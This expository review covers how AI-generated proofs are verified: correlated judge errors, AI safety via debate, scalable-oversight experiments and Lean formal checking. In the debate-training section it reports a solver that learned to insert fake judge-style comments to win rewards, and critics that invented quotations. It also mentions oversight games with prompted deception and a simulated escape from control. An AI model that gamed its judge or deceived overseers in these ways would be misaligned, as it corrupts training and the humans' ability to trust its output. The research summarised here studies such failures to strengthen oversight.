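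ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

of the false claims. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues compared model families using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without them, the share for the second kind of probe was 8.4% both within and across families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice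 of models matters far more than whether they come from different families.

If two judges have the 5% error rates of the earlier example, the base rate is again 1%, and the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula implies that 32% of the solutions that pass both checks are correct. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 raises this to 38%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving both judges' false-acceptance rates raises it to 50%. A more accurate second judge from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

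Solvers also share weaknesses with each other. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B on mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.80 between their per-problem success rates. Reassigning some of one model's attempts to the other raises coverage only if the second model does better on the problems the first keeps failing.

### Judges that accept their own mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether a judge is more generous to solvers that resemble it. They needed a measure of similarity that accuracy alone doesn't inflate, since two models that are right 90% of the time must agree often. Their measure, CAPA, is

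(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

To get the observed agreement on a multiple-choice question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always give one option a probability of 100%. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time and share a wrong answer 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical answers.

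Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

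This result can arise without favouritism, because a judge without an answer key will tend to accept the answer it would have given itself, even if that answer is wrong. The effect is the same for someone relying on the verdict, but the remedies differ. Hiding who wrote a solution, or rewriting it in a neutral style, might remove a preference for familiar text, but it can't supply knowledge that both models lack.

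Later work points to both causes. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites a study by Kuai and colleagues in which judges over-endorsed solvers more when the two models' behaviour was more closely related. It also cites Pombal and colleagues, who found that judges favoured their own model's work even when marking it against objective criteria. In their study, using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

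According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers rate AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. But when Sharma, Joachims and Dean examined real conference reviews, AI-assisted reviews appeared more lenient towards AI-assisted papers only until the researchers controlled for the papers' quality. Superficial features of a text can also make judges accept wrong answers.

### Whether mistakes grow more alike

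Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which *Three Ceilings* also cites, found highly correlated errors among larger and more accurate models from different providers. Separate studies by Kohli and by Gorbett and colleagues show that correlations were still substantial in 2026, but neither tests whether they rise with capability.

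Models can share fewer errors even as the correlation between their errors rises. For example, if two models are each wrong on 40% of problems with a correlation of 0.2, they are both wrong on 21% of problems by Gorbett and colleagues' formula. If two better models are each wrong on 10% with a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong on only 5.5%. But the second model is not a better check on the first in the stronger pair. It is right on 45% of the first model's errors, compared with 48% in the weaker pair. If the better models' errors were independent, it would be right on 90%.

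The evidence for the trend comes from multiple-choice tests of models released by early 2025. The trend is also only a correlation across models. Goel and colleagues point out that proving similarity causes a change in oversight would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse.

### Checking in the same conversation or a fresh one

The verifier most closely related to a solver is the solver itself. If a model writes a proof and is then asked in the same conversation whether the proof is right, its context still contains its earlier reasoning, including any assertion that a doubtful step is fine. A copy of the model that starts in a fresh context gets only the problem and the finished proof, so it has to work out for itself why each step should hold.

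Starting a fresh context doesn't remove errors the model learned in training. If the solver relied on a false lemma because of such an error, the new copy has learned the same error. Kohli and Gorbett and colleagues gave their models each item separately, with no earlier conversation, so the correlations they found occurred despite this precaution. They didn't compare it with checking inside a conversation.

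Shao and colleagues' solver judged its own proofs more leniently than a separate verifier did. But they had trained that verifier to find flaws, so the difference can't all be due to the context.

### Measuring shared errors

People who want to rely on several verifiers can first measure how much their errors overlap on problems with known answers. In Kohli's experiments, the estimated number of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, among the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. It compares the count with a baseline from other models, because some wrong answers are common to almost every model.

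Such measurements work best when errors are common, so it takes more graded work to find out whether better judges fail together. Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the MNLI items, but GPT-5 accepted only ten of the 158 wrong solutions in Hard2Verify. If a second judge accepted five of those ten, the true overlap could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

Measurements on one kind of problem may also be a poor guide to another. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out shared errors among the claims that two models accepted. On new claims from the same dataset, it ranked a shared error above a true claim 82% of the time. On datasets it hadn't seen, this fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that used only the better of the two models did just as well.

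They also devised a check that needs no labels. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "17 is prime" and "17 is not prime". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers, depending on the dataset. It can't find the rest, because in those cases both models accepted the false claim and consistently rejected the true one. A similar test for proofs would ask judges to assess a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation. Solvers could write the proof of the negation, since they sometimes write confident proofs of false statements.

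### Reducing shared errors

Better ways of combining the verdicts have helped only a little. The methods that Kohli found stable closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when they could weight the judges using correct answers. Gupta and Joshi note, however, that a method designed for correlated judges helped in another study. Iyengar found that adding judges to a majority vote can even increase the acceptance of wrong answers.

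Changing how a model delivers its verdict doesn't necessarily make its errors more independent either. Asking Kohli's judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Gorbett and colleagues' probes accepted fewer false claims together than the same models' text answers did (9.1% against 13.3%), but only because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers.

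Giving each verifier a different task looks more promising. Kohli tried several prompts, but gave all nine judges the same one each time. Naik and colleagues asked different questions about the same proof and combined the answers by vote, which did much better than a single prompt. In the Manin case, OSVerify succeeded with an older model where newer judges had failed. This is a single example, but it suggests that changing the procedure can matter more than changing the model.

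Tools can fail differently from language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which an AI verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. A rule-based program that compared answers with a key accepted none, though it rejected 10.4% of correct ones. But the program needed the key, and when a language model has to prepare a tool's input, the model's mistakes can affect the tool's results. In one study Gupta and Joshi review, AI-written tests meant to strengthen a weak test suite were defective 61.9% of the time. In another, a system translated answers into formal statements before trying to prove them, and 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

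## Weaker judges and stronger solvers: debate in theory and experiment

A verifier that could not have solved the problem itself depends on what the solver supplies. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers some hope, with proofs that a weak verifier can catch a far stronger solver in a false claim as long as the verifier can ask questions.

### Convincing a checker that can't find the answer

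Suppose a merchant says that two glasses hold different wines, but the customer can't taste any difference. The customer tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the glasses, keeping both the toss and any swap hidden from the merchant, then asks which is which. A merchant who can taste the difference always answers correctly. If the wines are the same, the merchant can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the customer that the wines differ, even though the customer still can't tell them apart.

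This is an *interactive proof*. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a limited verifier asks questions that the prover can't foresee. True claims should pass and false ones should almost always fail, whatever the prover answers. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast verifier can check any claim in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Modest" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and "fast" puts the same limit on running time.)

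The theorem needs an exact mathematical definition of the task. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem fails when some steps depend on human judgement, and whether a step in an English-language proof is adequately justified often depends on judgement.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt the idea to a person questioning an AI model. The person accepts a claim after it passes enough checks and rejects it at the first failure. The aim is to limit the chance of accepting each false claim, rather than the average error rate, which can be low even if a few false claims always pass. If a false claim passes each check with probability at most b, whatever happened in earlier checks, it passes all k checks with probability at most b^k.

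The value of b depends on the task. To test a claimed product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), a checker can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. This exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so five checks leave at most about a 3% chance of accepting one. Zhang and colleagues also describe an organiser who checks whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one, a random check finds the fault one time in 20. Going through all 20 requirements would be quicker than making the 59 random checks needed to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%.

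People also make mistakes when checking. If the organiser wrongly fails a sound item 2% of the time, a true claim survives five checks 90% of the time but 59 checks only 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees that allow for such mistakes, but they have no measurements from people, and anyone applying the method must supply the error rates. In simulations, a second model acted as the verifier. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

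A long proof is more like the schedule than the matrix product, because random checks will probably miss a single wrong step. The checker would do much better if someone pointed to that step.

### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving that job to a second AI model. Two models take turns making short statements about a question. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each model for winning. Each model therefore gains by exposing the other's false claims, including false objections. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say experiments would have to test in each setting.

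One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The rules require Alice to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob then picks which half to dispute.

| Disputed range | Alice's claim | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes: 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
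| 9–16 | 3 primes: 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 primes: 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 prime: 15 is prime and 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The full tree of ranges has 31 nodes, but the debate visited only five. The judge did four additions and tested one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to 2^100 takes about a hundred rounds, although no computer could check that many numbers one by one. If Alice had given the true counts throughout, Bob would have found no false half to dispute.

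### Why optimal play reaches PSPACE

Complexity theorists model the questions a judge can answer alone as the class P. If a solver supplies an answer, the judge can settle any question whose solutions it can check, which is the class NP. With an opponent to raise objections, the judge can also settle whether any answer survives every objection. Each further turn, such as a reply to the objection, adds another layer to the questions the judge can settle.

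If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. The proof is short because an older theorem shows that any such question can be rewritten as whether Alice can win a game whatever Bob plays. The two take turns moving, and a quick check at the end decides the winner. If the answer to the question is yes, Alice has a winning strategy, and otherwise Bob has one. The debaters play this game, and the judge only makes the final check. In the same way, a novice at Go can count the score after two masters have played, without understanding their moves.

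Shamir's theorem already covered PSPACE with a single prover, but debate has a simpler protocol that can also include steps left to human judgement. The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. In their only experiment, a small one, two programs revealed a few of an image's pixels to a weak classifier to argue over which digit the image showed. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

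### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob won the debate about primes by knowing which half of the range had the wrong count. Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that real debaters may not know where the fault is. Some dishonest tactics had remedies. For example, a debater might make an ambiguous statement and later choose the more convenient meaning. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the model when it makes the statement and question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued.

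They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both sides know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step. For example, Alice might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but no known efficient method finds the factors on an ordinary computer. Alice argues that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it, and splits that range in two. Bob knows that one half contains a factor but can't tell which, so he has to guess. After ten such splits, the debate has reached one of 1,024 small ranges, and Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance that it is the one with the factor. Otherwise, the debate ends at a range for which Alice's claim is true.

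The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there must be a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound proof. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which any step that anyone checks is almost certainly correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since the honest side could explain why primality tests are easier than finding factors. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. A dishonest debater could build one by repeatedly choosing a plausible subclaim that had about an even chance of being true even if the conclusion was false. After enough of these, the debater had several false but plausible claims to build on. Honest arguments also became long, with two reaching about 30 nodes before they were half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step.

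Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if the debaters could find a flaw in it, if it had one, by searching at random. That requires the argument to be either short enough to search or robust enough to remain valid unless it has many flaws. The two main theoretical replies since then correspond roughly to these two cases.

### Writing the whole argument down

The first reply is *doubly-efficient debate*, from the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Alice has to write out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads it all and names one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Because every step is written out, Bob can search the whole argument for the error. Each debater's work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the argument, while the number of human judgements stays fixed. The honest side wins even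 if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

People don't always agree on a step, so a second version lets Alice state how likely a person is to accept it. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study as flawed, predicting that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob disputes her prediction, a sample of people vote on that one study. The number of votes needed depends on how much small errors in the steps can change the conclusion. If changing every judgement by up to one percentage point can change the final probability by at most K points, the number of votes grows as K². This number is fixed for a given K, but it can be large. The protocol as printed needs roughly 20 million votes even for K = 1, though constants in such proofs are often very loose.

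The main limitation is that debate needs an argument made of steps that people can judge, and it must be short enough for Alice to write. A model may reach a conclusion quickly through concepts that people lack, and translating its reasoning into such steps might make it far too long. The theory also assumes that the debaters can predict people's judgements accurately and that those judgements are right. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each person saw only one step of an argument. Participants caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

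A second debater may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for the same kind of computation, one in which some steps rely on an outside source such as human judgement.

### Putting probabilities on the doubtful steps

The second reply applies to arguments too long to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's probability turns out to be, and a human decides the last round.

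Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, Bob is off by at most 1 point, and Alice gains very little by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low, using little more computation than Alice does.

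But an honest Alice with ten true subclaims could face the same 90% figures and also earn little. The protocol therefore needs *stability*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In a ρ-stable argument, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Overturning this claim requires reversing at least a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

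ρ is 10 for a proof in which ten steps must all be correct, because ten separate 10% doubts can add up to certainty that something is wrong. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument branches. With three levels of ten subclaims each, the argument has 1,000 steps at the bottom, and the guaranteed reward is 1 in 10,000. Bob's errors must be smaller than that for the reward to separate true claims from false ones. The bound on Bob's work grows with the square of the required accuracy, so it reaches 100 million times some further factors. Checking all 1,000 steps would take far less work. The method could therefore reduce the work of checking conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, but it offers little benefit for a proof in which every step is necessary.

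It also assumes that an honest Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim that might come up. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects a true claim but still doesn't reward a false one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors had found the error in the earlier version's definition of stability.

### Hiding a text from the judge

Most early experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could read only the parts they quoted, which a program checked against the text. In this setting, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate.

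A judge that can't see the story lacks facts, and a single true quotation may supply the one it needs. A less able judge may see every line of a proof and still not follow the argument. Quoting more of the proof won't help, so the debaters have to reduce the argument to something the judge can follow. Research proofs usually present this second problem.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine sets of two-option questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models served as judges. They compared debate with direct answering by the judge and with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Half the time, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer.

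When the judge couldn't see the text, debate beat both consultancy and direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the text worked best. When nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but its results against direct answering were mixed. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself. Consultancy is easy to beat because half the consultants argue for a wrong answer.

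In another version, the model chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant was about as convincing when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. People may resist a mistaken consultant better than the AI judges of 2024 did. In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, which resembled this kind of consultancy, the human participants outscored their unreliable assistant, though on different questions.

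### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on the same 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. The human experiments involved 507 judgements, and roughly half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific question in three turns of up to 100 words each. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement. The AI judges in the table were not told to hold any prior belief.

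| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly moved people toward the right answers, but they started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the first row, so the 57.6% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. The result is good evidence that debate corrects false beliefs and weaker evidence that people could then tell which statement was true. Letting groups discuss the debate before answering did not help, and combining their independent votes worked best.

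The AI judges answered most of the questions correctly before the debate. After it, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy was below chance, and Claude Sonnet 4's had fallen by an amount just short of statistical significance. In discussions among copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with a wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

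A less adversarial format may suit the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models that disagree work through the difference step by step instead of each trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, but the two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of models.

### One critic may be enough

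Much of debate's benefit may come from the first objection. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of code for human reviewers (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On naturally occurring errors by AI models, reviewers preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. They invented some bugs too, but people working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone and caught about as many real ones.

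*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined when a critic helps an AI judge, using code and logic problems that a program could mark. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In two pairings where critic and judge were about equally good, debate had no effect, and the judge did far less checking of its own after reading the critic's argument. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. These results are a reason to have a separate validation step, as OSVerify does.

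### Training the debaters

Debate theory concerns models that have learned to win, so tests with untrained debaters can mislead in either direction. An early training experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used the reading-comprehension setting. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve competition mathematics. The solver was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was right, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. With debate, the solver model also played a critic, which was rewarded with the remaining share.

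Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept roughly their initial reliability for much longer, and the share of correct answers stayed near its peak.

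| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because someone without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But the ability gap was modest. The judge could solve 67% of the problems itself, so the experiment didn't test a judge that depends entirely on the debaters.

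The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. When the team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge. Rebuttals had made no difference in the tests with untrained critics, perhaps because those critics had never learned to bluff.

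Similar training by Wells and colleagues in 2026 also made a solver more accurate, but its critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate training produces this result unless developers restrict the players.

### Oversight as a contest of skill

Debate experiments usually test a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict success from the size of the gap between overseer and system. They treated oversight as a game with a winner and gave models Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the system's rating in the game exceeds the overseer's by D points, the overseer wins with probability

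1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as the system trying to get past one. An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal rating, and a 9% chance if it is rated 400 points lower. Both ratings tend to rise with a model's general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured using ratings from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. How fast they rise depends on the game. In debate, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters became no harder to judge, which is encouraging. In a game about faults hidden in programs, general ability helped the side hiding the faults more than it helped the overseer.

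They then asked whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large gap in ability. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every link has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and both game ratings rise point for point with general ability. Suppose also that an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of equal ability. Overseeing the final system directly then succeeds 9% of the time. With four links of 200 points each, every overseer keeps a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. A fifth link would slightly lower this. If overseers have no advantage at equal ability, extra links only make failure more likely.

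For a system 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated success rate with the best number of links was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, which involved hidden roles, faulty programs and a simulated attempt to escape control. Debate's higher figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by choosing between the two sides at random.

The estimates come from simple games, with models prompted to behave deceptively. They also treat the links as independent. Engels and colleagues note that errors in a real chain could compound, for instance if a model that slipped past one overseer then oversaw the next model.

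## Formal proof checking and what it leaves to judgment

A formal proof checker has much less mathematical ability than the judges in those debates. It can't find a proof, and it treats a famous theorem the same as a trivial one. But it doesn't need a critic, because the solver has to write every step in an unambiguous language.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. This short example has one of each:

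```
import Mathlib

def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

theorem one_isPrime : IsPrime 1 :=
  fun d h => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)
```

Under this definition, a natural number p is prime if every d that divides p equals 1 or p. The theorem states that 1 is prime. The proof, on the last line, takes any number d and a proof h that d divides 1, and returns a proof that d equals 1.

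Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". To check a proof, Lean works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. Here `Nat.dvd_one.mp` is a library theorem saying that if d divides 1, then d equals 1. Applying it to h gives "d = 1", and `Or.inl` turns this into "d = 1 or d = 1", which is what the definition requires when p is 1. If the proof used a library theorem about some other fact instead, the types wouldn't match and Lean would reject the proof.

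A small program called the *kernel* makes this comparison. People rarely write the proof objects by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and build the object, or they ask an AI model. *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust the tactic, because an error in it leaves the proof unfinished and can't produce a false theorem. Nobody has to trust an AI solver either, for the same reason.

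An author can still cheat in visible ways, by writing `sorry` in place of a missing proof or by adding an assumption as a new axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. For ordinary mathematics, the list has at most three entries: the axiom of choice, a rule that statements which imply each other are equal, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as equal.

The first line of the example imports Mathlib, Lean's shared library. It holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 years of human work. AI models can now translate proofs into formal language far faster, a process called *autoformalisation*. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced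 a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime, but the definition in the example mistakenly includes it. The proof is still valid because Lean relies only on that definition for the meaning of "prime."

Some errors of this kind are easy to catch because they make the statement impossible to prove. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it will compile, so somebody will notice. An error that makes the statement easier to prove can go unnoticed, because a proof will still compile.

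Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a translation error from a test called FaithformBench. An AI translator received a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level statements; 89.5% of the translations compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.

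A theorem's assumptions can also exclude the object it is supposed to be about. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a reviewer examined a theorem named RH, after the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem was trivial, and it assumed a symmetry between the values at s and 1 − s that the Riemann zeta function lacks. For example, when s is 3, 1 − s is −2, and the zeta function is about 1.202 at 3 but 0 at −2.

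Good statements are short and rely on definitions that other people have vetted. *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)* (2026) rules out a network of 266 points in which each point has 45 neighbours, linked points share no neighbours and unlinked points share nine. Its conclusion, stated in Lean, fits on one line and uses Mathlib's definition of such a network, although the proof takes 258 files.

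Other statements need definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that they are right. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a list that was too generous would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof can't rule out that error.

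One way to test a translation is to translate it back. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), one model turned each Lean statement back into literal English, and a second compared the result with the original, looking for changed conclusions or missing assumptions. The second model has the error rates of an AI judge, but it reads only a statement instead of a whole proof.

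### Three layers, and ten results from August

El Louadi's August 2026 paper on verification and adjudication separates three layers of checking. The first is whether the steps follow from one another, which the kernel settles. The second is whether the formal statement means what people intended to ask. The third is whether the result matters.

The size of the second layer can be measured. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an internal model, with Lean proofs. By El Louadi's count, the proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements that somebody had to audit to 55.6 kilobytes, about 370 times less. At a typical 2,500 characters a page, that is about 22 pages to audit instead of 8,000. But the statements used 218 definitions written for them, which, unlike Mathlib's, had not been in use for years.

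noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that OpenAI made the audit easier than usual by listing twelve main theorems with their names, files and axioms, so that a reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages of prose. The 218 definitions make the job bigger than that. The same list gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI had done the reviewing.

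People had already done much of the third layer's work, deciding whether the answers are worth having, when they chose the problems. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI picked questions whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. When a model picks its own questions, somebody still has to make that judgment.

*ProofVMM* (2026) proposes separating the first two layers in published claims. It gives each claim one score from 0 to 4 for how completely Lean has checked the proof, and a second score that counts only after an audit of the statement. The distinction matters in practice. Of the 290 papers in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. In one case, a paper on a conjecture from 1960, the Lean code proves a corollary instead.

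### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

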